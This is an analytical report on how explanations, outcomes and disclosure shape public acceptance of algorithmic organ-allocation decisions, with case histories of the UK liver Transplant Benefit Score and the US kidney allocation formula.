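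These experiments also did not isolate the effect of knowing who loses. Participants read about a named boy in Robert's story and a category of patients in the IVF article, but the two stories also differed in many other ways. In practice, the public often learns of a rationing decision through one patient. *Between Powerful Patient Stories and "Death Calculator"* (Sørensen, 2026) examines how journalists balance such patients' perspectives against public finances when a health service can't do everything. Patients who benefit from a refusal may never know it, so newspapers are unlikely to feature them alongside the person who was refused.

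The Swedish results may not show that institutions should wait until after a decision to say anything, because the open and closed processes differed in what people could see as well as when they could see it. An institution that waits also risks someone else disclosing the information first. *Do We Really Care Who Opened the Door?* (Mackeviciute, 2019) reports two small experiments, with 151 and 240 people, in which government institutions and their decisions seemed less legitimate when outsiders disclosed the information. Institutions that released it voluntarily seemed no more legitimate than those that kept it secret, so for a hospital the main benefit of publishing a painful trade-off may be that nobody can leak it.

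## How explanations affect the acceptance of decisions made by algorithms

People seem to judge an algorithm's decision in much the same way as a committee's. They care most about the result and the rule that produced it. Telling them that a computer made the decision, or how the software works, does little to make them accept it, but giving a reason specific to the individual case does more. These findings come from surveys and experiments in which nobody was actually denied a liver or a hospital bed, and most of the decisions studied were much less serious.

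### Which rules people accept for donor livers

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) asked 172 British adults about using AI to decide who gets a donor liver. About 69% found it acceptable, compared with 84% for AI in medicine generally. Most expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but 73% thought it would be less likely to consider the details of each case, and 62% thought it would dehumanise health care. The more strongly people held this last view, the less acceptable they found AI, while expecting it to be consistent made no clear difference.

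Participants also considered 13 factors that might move a patient up or down the waiting list. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, give some of the figures from the same survey:

| Reason to give a patient priority | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| Higher predicted chance of survival | 93% |
| More likely to take medication after the transplant | 79% |
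| Likely to drink less alcohol in future | 77% |
| Less likely to commit a crime | 25% |
| Likely to contribute more to society | 21% |

Most participants also accepted urgency, years of life gained, quality of life, youth and lighter drinking in the past. Most thought that past crimes, social disadvantage and gender were irrelevant. Some participants answered as if a transplant committee would apply these factors and others as if AI would, but the two groups' answers hardly differed.

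When participants divided 100 points among five qualities in a decision-maker, accuracy received the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. This is weak evidence that people can do without explanations, because the participants had not just been denied a donor liver, and an outsider can't tell whether a system is accurate or impartial without learning something about how it works or what it has decided.

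Acceptance also matters because the public donates the livers. Asked whether they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated livers, about 73% of participants disagreed and 10.5% agreed. If a tenth of donors withdrew, a new formula would have to get about 11% more benefit from each remaining liver to make up the loss. But people who say they would be less likely to donate may still do so, and some may never have intended to.

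### Winning and losing

In the spring of 2021, when most Germans could not yet get a COVID-19 vaccine, researchers told 1,602 of them about a decision on who should be vaccinated first. The decision-maker was either an algorithm or the national vaccination commission, and the first group was either teachers or prisoners. Participants rated the decision 0.66 points less legitimate on a five-point scale when it favoured prisoners rather than teachers. Trust in the algorithm or the commission did not soften this reaction. But the researchers gave participants no reason for the decision. Some might have reacted differently if they had read that prisoners were at high risk of catching the virus.

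Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, varied the result and the explanation together. Each of 929 German adults took part in four imaginary allocations, of tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences and waited while the AI system supposedly collected those of other people. Before learning the result, they read one of three things:

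- No explanation.
- A short list of the factors that the AI had considered.
- A technical account of the algorithm, with a diagram of a neural network and a table of what other participants had asked for.

The researchers decided at random whether participants got what they wanted, but this still affected every rating more than anything else did. After winning, participants trusted the AI more, found its decision more acceptable and were more willing to use it again. They also thought the procedure was fairer, although winners and losers had gone through the same one. If a hospital asks patients whether its procedure was fair, their answers will therefore depend partly on whether they got a bed.

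People also care about results that affect somebody else. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine online surveys, each with about 400 to 500 Americans. Participants read short descriptions of companies using algorithms to choose adverts, suggest music, remove videos, hire staff or pay insurance claims. They rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100. The average rating was +33 when the person in the description got a good result and −4 when the result was bad.

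### Notices, technical detail and reasons

The explanations in the German allocation experiment had no detectable effect. Esch and colleagues compared statistical models with and without an effect of explanation, and for acceptance the data favoured the model without one by roughly 300 to 1. They had expected a short explanation to work best, especially for people who lost out in the allocation, but it didn't help those people either.

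The short explanation may have failed because it was so general. For allocating tasks at work, the explanation was that the AI had weighed people's preferences, experience and working style against the available tasks. Someone who didn't get the task he wanted could not learn why from this.

Martin and Waldman tested the kinds of statement that companies and regulators often propose. In one survey, participants read only about the decision and rated it +25.5 on average. In another, they also read about one of five safeguards, and the average was +18.6. Compared with a plain notice that a computer had made the decision, a statement that the company had carried out an impact assessment lowered the rating by 6.6 points, or by 4.6 points when the descriptions also gave the result. Only a right to appeal did better than the notice both with and without the result.

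These differences are small on a 200-point scale, but they go against the hope that an impact statement will reassure people. Perhaps the statement makes people wonder what needed assessing, but Martin and Waldman didn't test this.

Giving people reasons for a decision works better. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 German adults three decisions by public authorities. The decisions concerned a refugee's request to move to a centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate's application for a master's degree in psychology. Each decision came in a letter that was either signed by an official or said the process was fully automated.

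There were five kinds of letter, one of which gave no reason. In the daycare case, the second kind said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The third added the general rule that places depended on capacity, distance and the starting date. The fourth also told the mother that the centres she had chosen had no free places. The fifth told her instead that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

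Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reference to regulations | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General rule | +0.48 | +0.34 |
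| Rule and what would have changed the result | +1.10 | +0.74 |
| Rule and why this applicant got this result | +1.22 | +0.82 |

The two individual reasons did about equally well overall, but in the daycare case people preferred the explanation that the centres were full. The other reason may have sounded as if the mother were to blame for wanting a place within walking distance.

The gain from a general rule is hard to reconcile with the result for the short explanation in the other German experiment. The experiments used different decisions and measures, and Henning and Langenbach's participants judged letters to other people rather than their own results. Still, both experiments suggest that describing the system in general terms achieves much less than addressing the individual case.

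A hospital could give a patient who has missed out on a liver a general rule, such as that it chooses whoever is likely to benefit most. Or it could give her an individual reason, such as that the formula predicted she would gain two years of life from this liver and another patient would gain five. The individual reason would probably seem fairer to most readers, but it might not seem fairer to her.

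### When the reason is what people object to

An explanation can also lower acceptance by revealing a rule that people think is wrong. Some of Martin and Waldman's descriptions said the company had based its decision partly on the person's race. With this information, average ratings fell from +33 to −34 for decisions with good results and from −4 to −44 for those with bad results. Participants rated a decision that helped someone but used race lower than one that harmed someone with no mention of race. In one survey, learning that the decision depended on the day of the week lowered ratings by 31 points, compared with 40 for race.

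This limits what we can conclude from the experiment on garden plots and kindergarten places. Its explanations contained nothing that most people would object to, so they were unlikely to make anyone angry. If a hospital's formula uses a factor that the public rejects, publishing the formula may greatly affect whether people accept its decisions.

The liver survey contained a small experiment of this kind. Participants read about two patients waiting for the same liver. An AI, whose predictions were right 90% of the time, predicted that one patient was twice as likely as the other to reject the liver and lose it within six months. The reason was either that his immune system was more primed to attack a new liver or that he was less likely to take his medication. 92% of participants agreed that the other patient should come first when the reason was the immune system, compared with 70% when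 it was the medication.

The predicted outcome and the accuracy were the same in both versions, so the reason must account for the gap. But participants may have doubted that anyone could predict behaviour so accurately. Participants were also told in both versions that the prediction came from a genetic test, which is easier to believe about an immune reaction than about forgetting to take pills.

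Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that predictions based on a patient's drinking and predictions based on his immune system deserve equal treatment, because in both cases the liver is more likely to fail and another patient would have gained more from it. One objection is that people have some control over their behaviour and should have a chance to prove a prediction wrong. A man who is denied a liver because AI expects him to start drinking again, and who is still sober five years later, may feel wronged in a way that a man denied one because of his immune system does not, since the second man will probably never find out whether the prediction about him was correct.

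A list of a model's inputs may not reveal that the model predicts behaviour. The formula that ranks patients for liver transplants in Britain takes account of hepatitis C. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that hepatitis C affects the outcome medically but can also be a proxy for injecting drugs. Someone who approves of medical predictions but not behavioural ones could read the list and see nothing wrong with it.

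### The stakes and human involvement

People are less willing to accept an algorithm when more depends on its decision. In the survey that described only the type of decision, Martin and Waldman's participants rated hiring and insurance decisions 47 points lower than choices of adverts and music. A good result also made less difference for hiring and insurance, where it was rated only 27 points higher than a bad one, compared with about 60 for adverts and music. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a computer to get an easy decision right and judge it more harshly when it doesn't. If the pattern extends to transplants, a hospital can't rely on good results to persuade people to accept its algorithm.

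The type of task also matters. Esch and colleagues asked participants to place each task on a scale from entirely human to entirely mechanical, and those who considered a task more mechanical rated the AI more highly. The average placement for each of the four tasks was close to the middle, but individuals disagreed widely. Deciding who gets a liver involves both calculation and moral judgment, so people would probably also disagree about where it falls on the scale.

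In the liver survey, 87% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI. But when Martin and Waldman told people that a company had hired a professional to oversee the algorithm, ratings were 6.5 points lower than with a plain notice in one survey and no different in another. The professional worked for the company, and nothing in the descriptions suggested that he or she could change the decision, whereas the committee could override the AI.

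People may not accept an algorithm's decisions without human involvement, even if the decisions are good and the process is fair. In an experiment with 572 Germans about dividing the European Union's budget, participants considered an algorithm that decided alone less legitimate than politicians. The researchers concluded that voters might see even a system that decided well, fairly and openly as illegitimate.

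A good reason can close much of the gap in acceptance between automated and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach's participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones when the letter gave no reason, but only about 0.2 points lower when it gave an individual reason. This may be because an individual reason shows that the decision took at least some details of the case into account, which addresses a common worry in the liver survey that AI overlooks them.

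### Why a better average may not persuade people

Research on self-driving cars suggests that saving more lives than the old way of deciding is a weaker defence of an algorithm than it looks, though a hospital might prefer to use it. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people. In the first, 1,745 Americans chose the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a lift from a ride-sharing company. Some were asked about a self-driving car, and others about a car with a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated.

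Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that introducing the cars at that level of safety instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

This is partly because people think they drive very well. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. Suppose average drivers have 100 accidents over a certain distance. A car that is 10% safer has 90, but the median participant expects to have only 34. To that person, the car seems more than two and a half times as dangerous as his or her own driving.

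Most drivers could have fewer accidents than average if a few reckless drivers caused most accidents, but most can't be safer than the median driver. In the second study, 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers and still overestimated their own safety.

Overconfidence only partly explains why people resist self-driving cars. When a car was 75% or 90% safer than the average driver, more people would accept it with a human at the wheel than without one, although the risk was the same. Shariff and colleagues found both overconfidence and this preference for human drivers hard to overcome. Few people had ridden in a self-driving car when the studies were done, so attitudes may have changed since.

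Patients may likewise believe that an average doesn't apply to them, and some will be right. Suppose a new formula reduces deaths on a waiting list from 100 a year to 90. It might save 30 people who would have died under the old formula but lead to the deaths of 20 who would have lived. A patient who objects because the new formula moves her down the list may understand it perfectly well, unlike a driver who mistakenly refuses a safer car because she overrates her own driving. The average improvement is a good reason for a health service to adopt the formula, but it doesn't show that this patient is better off.

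### Imagined decisions and empty reasons

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Those in the allocation experiment knew that its results would not affect them, and the liver survey recruited members of the public, not patients on the waiting list. The outcome would probably matter even more to people facing a real refusal. It is harder to guess whether a reason would matter more or less to them. A patient with months to live might read the explanation closely, or might be too upset to care what it said.

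The way researchers ask also affects the answer. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues didn't offer a human alternative when they asked whether AI was acceptable, because people often prefer the human when they have to compare. They acknowledge that this may have produced a more favourable answer, so the 69% who accepted AI might still prefer a committee. Martin and Waldman's participants rated 20 to 30 descriptions in about ten minutes. Someone who has just read several decisions that didn't mention race will notice one that does, whereas a patient usually receives a single decision and has nothing to compare it with.

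The studies also measure different reactions: whether people find AI acceptable in general, whether they think a letter treats someone fairly, and whether they agree to get into a car. An improvement in one may not carry over to the others, and none of them shows that a person would accept a refusal that might lead to their death.

The most awkward problem is that a reason can make a decision seem fairer without containing any information. An applicant learns almost nothing from being told that a public authority followed the applicable regulations, since every authority is supposed to do so. Yet people found both human and automated decisions fairer when given this reason. In the university case, when a human had made the decision, people found it as fair with this reason as with individual reasons, and fairer than with the general rule. An institution that chose its letters by how fair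 people found them might therefore have picked the one that told the student least.

Asking people whether they understood the decision wouldn't necessarily help. When Henning and Langenbach asked, the answers closely followed the fairness ratings. Someone who finds a letter fair may just feel that she understands it. It would be better to ask her why the applicant failed and what might have changed the result, because the empty letter contains neither answer.

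### Persuasion

Language models make it easier to raise acceptance without improving anything else. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A patient asked to accept that someone else will get a liver may be much harder to persuade than a charity donor. But if a hospital told a model to write whatever explanation patients were most likely to accept, the explanations could win acceptance for bad decisions as well as good ones.

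Suppose a hospital sends out 100 refusals, of which 80 are correct and 20 are based on a wrong blood result. If the patients get a plain letter that gives the result, 50 of the 80 who were correctly refused accept the decision, and so do 5 of the 20 who were wrongly refused. If they get a more persuasive letter instead, those numbers rise to 76 and 18. The persuasive letter raises total acceptance from 55 to 94, but it also reduces the number of patients who question a mistaken refusal from 15 to 2.

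The hospital would see only the totals, because it doesn't know which refusals are mistaken. If its goal were acceptance, it would choose the second letter. Patients would be calmer, but 13 more of them would lose the chance to have a mistaken refusal corrected.

Explanations can still be warm and easy to read. A clear and kind letter may help a patient find the mistake, and many of the 30 who rejected a correct decision after the plain letter may have been distressed needlessly. Before using a letter, a hospital could check that it doesn't make volunteers less likely to question a refusal with a visible error, such as a blood result that doesn't match the patient's record.

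## How patients learned of and challenged two organ-allocation formulas

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked UK patients who need a liver and determined who gets the first offer of many donated livers. It tends to put older patients ahead of younger ones. A patient group warned of this three years before the launch, but the problem became widely known only after a newspaper investigation in 2023. Americans had a similar argument about a kidney formula before it came into force, but their concern was that it would favour younger patients over older ones.

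### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Under the old system, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, replaced this with a national list. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores every compatible adult for that liver, and the person with the highest score gets the offer. If that patient's doctors turn it down, the offer goes to the person with the next highest score.

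The score covers adults with long-term liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer. Children and emergencies have separate arrangements. About half of donated livers come from people who died after their hearts stopped, and local centres still choose who gets those.

NHS Blood and Transplant's launch slides, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, describe two statistical models. One estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, based on the records of 3,859 people without cancer and 660 with it. The other estimates how long the same patient would survive with the liver on offer, based on 2,495 transplants in people without cancer and 430 in people with it. Together, the models used 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and 7 about the donor.

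Both models define survival slightly unusually. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the waiting-list model counts patients who become too ill to stay on the list as having died, and the transplant model does the same for patients whose new liver fails.

The score is survival with the transplant minus survival without it, counted over five years. Public descriptions of what this means differ. The British Liver Trust, a charity, told patients that it compares their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues describe it in one place as a difference in how long people would live and in another as a difference in their chances of living five years.

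The launch slides show that the score is the area between two survival curves over five years, which is the extra time a patient can expect to be alive during those years. Suppose two patients would do equally well with a new liver, but without one the first would die after three months and the second after four years. A score based on the chance of being alive at five years would treat them alike, because neither would live that long without a transplant. The actual score puts the first patient nearly four years ahead.

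### Why a 65-year-old can outrank a 30-year-old

The table below uses invented figures to show how the calculation works. It gives the number still alive out of 100 patients like each of these two.

| | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Average time alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, with transplant | 100 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 4.6 years |
| Aged 30, without | 100 | 80 | 68 | 56 | 46 | 40 | 3.2 years |
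| Aged 65, with transplant | 100 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 82 | 4.4 years |
| Aged 65, without | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 2.0 years |

The last column shows the average number of years each patient lives over the five years. Among the 65-year-olds without a transplant, the number alive falls from 100 to 60 in the first year, so about 80 are alive on average and together they live about 80 years. Adding the other four years, calculated the same way, gives 200 years, or 2.0 per patient.

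The 30-year-old gains 1.4 years from a transplant (4.6 − 3.2) and the 65-year-old gains 2.4 (4.4 − 2.0). In days, their scores are about 511 and 876, so the liver goes to the 65-year-old. The real formula seems to use days too, since the launch slides give example scores of 690 and 304 for two patients with different liver diseases.

Suppose the calculation covered the rest of their lives. A 30-year-old who is still alive after five years might live another 30 years with a transplant or 5 without one. For the 65-year-old, those figures might be 10 and 2.

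| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain within five years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Gain after five years | 23.8 years | 8.0 years |
| Lifetime gain | 25.2 years | 10.4 years |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as much, but almost all of that gain comes after the formula has stopped counting.

The 65-year-old ranks higher because the waiting-list model predicts an earlier death without a transplant, and the cap leaves out the later decades that would have outweighed this. Under the cap, the two patients would tie if their survival curves were the same for the first five years. Giving 100 livers to people like the 65-year-old leaves 72 more of them alive five years later, compared with 46 more if the livers go to people like the 30-year-old. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths in the near future could therefore see both tables and still reasonably choose the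 65-year-old.

The cap also makes the second model less useful. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so this part of the score hardly varies. In the invented example, the patients differ by 0.2 years with a transplant and 1.2 years without one. The score therefore depends mostly on need, although the formula is supposed to balance need against benefit.

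### The warning in 2015

The developers set the cap at five years because they had data for that long. In 2015, a patient group warned them through official channels that the cap would underestimate how much younger people gain. In the warning, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group said that children would keep their priority for small livers, but young adults would have to compete with everyone else. It added that waiting for years is particularly damaging to someone trying to start a career or a family.

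The group could work this out without the equations, as long as it knew that the formula counted only five years. The committee of liver specialists overseeing the scheme approved it in principle in May of the same year, and the five-year cap remained in place.

The developers had also simulated how four ways of allocating livers would have worked in 2013, when 1,287 people joined the list and 629 donors' livers were available.

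| Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Patient with the shortest survival without a transplant (need) | 48 | 5,187 |
| Patient with the longest survival after it (utility) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Patient with the biggest difference (benefit) | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule did best, and NHS Blood and Transplant told doctors that it could save 45 more lives a year. But ranking people by need alone would have saved just as many. The extra 75 years of life under the benefit rule come to about three weeks for each person on the list. The totals don't show who would gain or lose. Other slides illustrate how the score changes with the patient's disease, the size of a tumour and the donor's weight for height, but none illustrates how it changes with the patient's age.

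The prediction of survival without a transplant was also less reliable than a five-year curve suggests. Few people are still waiting after two years, because most have received a liver, died or left the list. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models, its statisticians had so little data on the later years that they agreed to use a simulated curve based partly on other registries.

People who get livers tend to be the sickest, so the survival of those left on the list can make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who had not yet had a transplant, which made the estimates less precise. The service still calculates each score to five decimal places, the last of which represents less than a second if the unit is a day.

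### The formula that thought cancer was good for you

The score's first public failure involved patients with cancer. If two patients were otherwise the same, the waiting-list model predicted that the one with cancer would live longer. This prediction lowered the score of the patient with cancer, and for about the first three years of the scheme, people with cancer rarely got livers through it. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) described the problem in *The Lancet*.

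The developers had built separate models for people with and without cancer, using different sets of patients. Each model might describe its own patients reasonably well, but the scheme put both groups on one list. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Nobody could see the anomaly by reading either equation, only by changing one patient's diagnosis and comparing the results.

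The models also included the year a patient joined the list, which led to another hidden choice. The data ended in 2012, so someone had to decide which year to assign to patients who joined later. The scheme treated them as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. Among patients without cancer, those who joined in 2006 had the highest estimated risk of any year in the data, about one and a half times the risk for those who joined in 2012. It isn't clear how much this contributed to the cancer problem, but the statisticians later decided to treat new patients like the most recent ones.

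NHS Blood and Transplant's own monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were getting few liver offers. Specialists agreed in November 2019 to set up a group to examine the estimates, and the service corrected the score in 2022. Meanwhile, doctors could give cancer patients livers from the half of donors outside the scheme, but patients who relied on the score waited years for the correction.

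The update introduced a similar oddity. In the new model for people without cancer, being in hospital lowered the predicted risk of dying on the waiting list by about 45%. The update also kept the five-year cap.

### How Sarah Meredith found out

When the scheme began, the charity PSC Support told people already on the waiting list to expect a letter explaining it (PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*). Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned about the score by accident. Narayanan and colleagues summarise her story from a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation. Her liver doctors didn't know even the basics of the formula. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She discovered that her doctors couldn't override the score and that she couldn't appeal against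 it.

She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score, and his team. It showed her how strongly the formula favoured older people. With a tool like this, a patient can enter her own test results, change only her age and see how her score changes. This is a fair test of an allocation formula, because she wants to know how it treats an older person with the same results. Changing one fact alone can mislead someone who wants to know her medical risk, as the diabetes web page showed.

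Staff had told Meredith that the score was too complicated for her. Few doctors could follow its equations either, but even without understanding them, she could see that they were unfair to her.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that for people under 45 it was "impossible for you to score high enough", however ill they were. He said patients found this particularly unfair because younger people are more often born with liver disease or develop it as children, while older people more often get it through drinking or other habits. This argument is separate from the one about years of life, and would apply even if a formula counted whole lifetimes. It would also be hard to write into a formula, because somebody would have to decide how much priority a patient should lose for drinking.

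A 2024 modelling study supported the complaint about age. Attia, Webb and colleagues, quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), found that the formula predicts a greater benefit for older people. Some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have scored higher than many younger patients with severe disease. In practice, liver allocation had shifted from younger to older patients since the scheme began.

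### Whether the score saved lives

The developers respond that the scheme did what they designed it to do. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared national records from before and after the change. In the scheme's first two years, fewer people died on the waiting list, people survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants did not get worse. These outcomes matter most to someone who has just joined the list, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

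Death rates on the waiting list also became more equal across age groups. A defender of the score could say that older people used to be more likely to die waiting and that the scheme removed this disadvantage.

But comparing results before and after the change can't show which part of it helped, because the service introduced the score and the national list on the same day. A very sick patient in a region with few donors could now get a liver from anywhere in the country, which might have saved lives even with a much simpler formula. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from the national list, from better predictions of who would die without a transplant, or from both. The 2013 simulation supports their suspicion, since ranking by need prevented as many deaths as ranking by benefit.

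None of this answers Meredith's objection, because a scheme can reduce total deaths and still give too little weight to what a 31-year-old would lose. Counting deaths on the list weighs every patient equally, regardless of how long each might have lived.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the scheme after several years. In March 2025, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited liver recipients, people still waiting and their families to fill in a survey. The trust's guide explained that the service could give a liver to the patient who was sickest, would live longest with it or would gain most from it, and that these were often different people. It listed arguments for and against each goal in plain language. But the arguments didn't mention age, and the guide gave the inaccurate description of the score, so people could answer carefully without knowing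 about the scheme's most disputed effect.

Seven patient organisations sent a joint response in April. They asked the service to publish the calculation in a form patients could understand, submit it to peer review and reconsider how it treated age. They also wanted the scheme to take account of quality of life. One person who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide while waiting. A formula that measures only survival gives no priority to patients who are suffering like this but are likely to stay alive.

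The service presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September, one for charities and one for patients, families and the public (PSC Support's *NLOS* notice). The draft proposed large changes:

- A simpler score based on need, with quality of life and further medical factors added.
- No use of age as an unadjusted variable.
- A calculator that patients and others could use to work out a score.
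- An appeals process for patients who disagree with their priority.

A national panel has heard appeals since 2011. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's job as reviewing people who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the list, so a patient who was already on the list and thought her score was wrong needed another way to challenge it.

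PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. In its *NLOS* response, the group welcomed the calculator and asked for appeals to begin immediately, but argued that an appeals process couldn't work unless patients could see and understand their scores. It also asked the service to let local centres keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, at least until the new scheme had proved fair. Doctors had used those livers to help some patients whom the score left waiting.

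PSC Support was right to be cautious about a score based on need. The hypothetical 65-year-old would live 2.0 years without a transplant and the 30-year-old 3.2 years, so ranking them by need also puts the older patient first. That order would change only if the new score treated age differently or gave the younger patient credit for something else, such as poor quality of life. The draft proposed both, but the review acknowledged that doctors lack well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose.

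But a formula that ignores age will underestimate older people's need if they really do die sooner while waiting. Narayanan and colleagues prefer collecting better data, or adjusting the formula until the ages of the people who get livers match what the public considers fair.

The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting it into practice. Rowe had helped write two published criticisms of the formula he is now helping to replace, the letter about the cancer anomaly and the study on age.

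Official records don't show that patients have yet gained a calculator or a right to appeal. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, still ranks people by the Transplant Benefit Score, which now uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. In July 2026, the service's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the old score and gave no formula. PSC Support had complained in September 2025 that the service still hadn't made some changes agreed more than five years earlier.

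On 2 December 2026, while liver patients waited, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), doctors and families had objected that children waited five times longer than adults. The old rule placed children behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. Parents could see from this one-sentence rule that children lost out, while young adults with liver disease needed a calculator to see that their formula put them at a disadvantage.

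### American kidneys and the opposite complaint

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) tells the story of the American kidney formula. For years, the United States ranked most kidney patients mainly by how long they had waited. Patients could understand this, but a kidney that might have lasted decades sometimes went to someone with only a few years to live.

In 2007 and 2008, a committee of the national transplant network proposed a score called Life Years From Transplant. Like the British score, it subtracted expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one, but it covered whole lifetimes. It also counted a year on dialysis as worth less than a year with a working kidney.

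The network held public meetings and published simulations, which forecast that Americans would gain many years of life overall and that younger people would get a larger share of the kidneys. Older patients and some doctors objected because a 30-year-old who had just joined the list could get a kidney ahead of a 60-year-old who had waited for years. Critics also thought the score was too complicated and its predictions too uncertain.

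Both countries wanted to give organs to the people who would benefit most, but they had opposite arguments about that goal. A formula that counts five years of benefit can favour older patients, while one that counts a lifetime favours younger ones. Someone who hears only that a scheme "maximises benefit" can't tell which kind of formula it uses.

The network dropped the score and published another proposal in 2011. The 20% of patients with the longest expected survival would be offered the best 20% of kidneys first, and most other kidneys would go to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that matching by age might break the law against age discrimination, so the committee abandoned that part.

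The rules that came into force in December 2014 kept the arrangement for the best fifth of kidneys. For the rest, waiting time still mattered most, but the network now counted it from the start of dialysis, so people whose doctors had been slow to refer them no longer lost their place. People whose immune systems made a match hard to find got extra priority. *Access to Transplantation and Transplant Outcome Measures (ATTOM)* notes that the procedure considers both the patient's expected survival and the kidney's quality. But the survival estimate uses only age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. The network offers a public calculator for it.

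This compromise gave up some of the years of life that the original score might have gained. Older patients had reduced their losses, but in simulations people over 50 still received slightly fewer transplants.

Narayanan and colleagues credit the public process with finding flaws the developers had missed and making the result more legitimate. They also point out that the process took a decade, while a much worse system stayed in place. People may have died because of the delay. But the British scheme took just as long. NHS Blood and Transplant set up its first working group in 2007 and launched the score in 2018, so listening less to patients about age doesn't seem to have saved time.

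### What each disclosure made possible

| | UK livers | US kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Published | Published |
| Objective | Public descriptions vague or inconsistent about the five years | Lifetime gain, stated in the proposal |
| Individual scores | Unofficial calculator; official one recommended in 2025 | Official calculator for expected survival |
| Effects on age groups | Became widely known after the launch | Simulated and debated before adoption |

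Publishing the inputs did the least good in the British case. Age was on the list, but the list didn't show whether being older helped or hurt a patient, so someone who read all of it could reasonably have expected a score for "benefit" to favour the young. The current policy also lists donor type as one of its 22 factors, with a note that it has no effect at present because the scheme handles only one type.

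The objective was far more informative, provided that people knew exactly what it was. Knowing about the five-year limit let the patient group predict the problem in 2015, and older Americans could likewise see what a lifetime score would mean for them. Patients who want to know whether a formula suits them may learn more from the period over which it counts benefit than from all 28 variables.

A calculator helped Meredith see how the objective affected someone like her. She would have learned much less from her own score alone, because she had to compare it with an older patient's. A British patient's score also changes with each liver, and her rank depends on who else is compatible. If she learns that she scored 500 for the last liver, she still doesn't know whether she ranked second or two-hundredth.

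An institution can easily calculate how a formula affects different groups, which a patient would struggle to discover alone. NHS Blood and Transplant had already simulated 1,287 people. It could have published how many livers each age group would get, as the Americans did, so that people could debate the figures before the formula was used. Most respondents to the British survey on AI and livers accepted youth as a reason for priority, so the figures might have been strongly contested.

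Still, the two histories can't prove that publishing simulations causes an institution to change its plans. The British developers went ahead despite a clear written warning. The Americans faced a law against age discrimination, which may have influenced the committee more than the public meetings did. The organs also differ, because dialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive for years, so a country can rank them largely by waiting time. Liver patients have no equivalent treatment, and many of the sickest would die if they were ranked that way.

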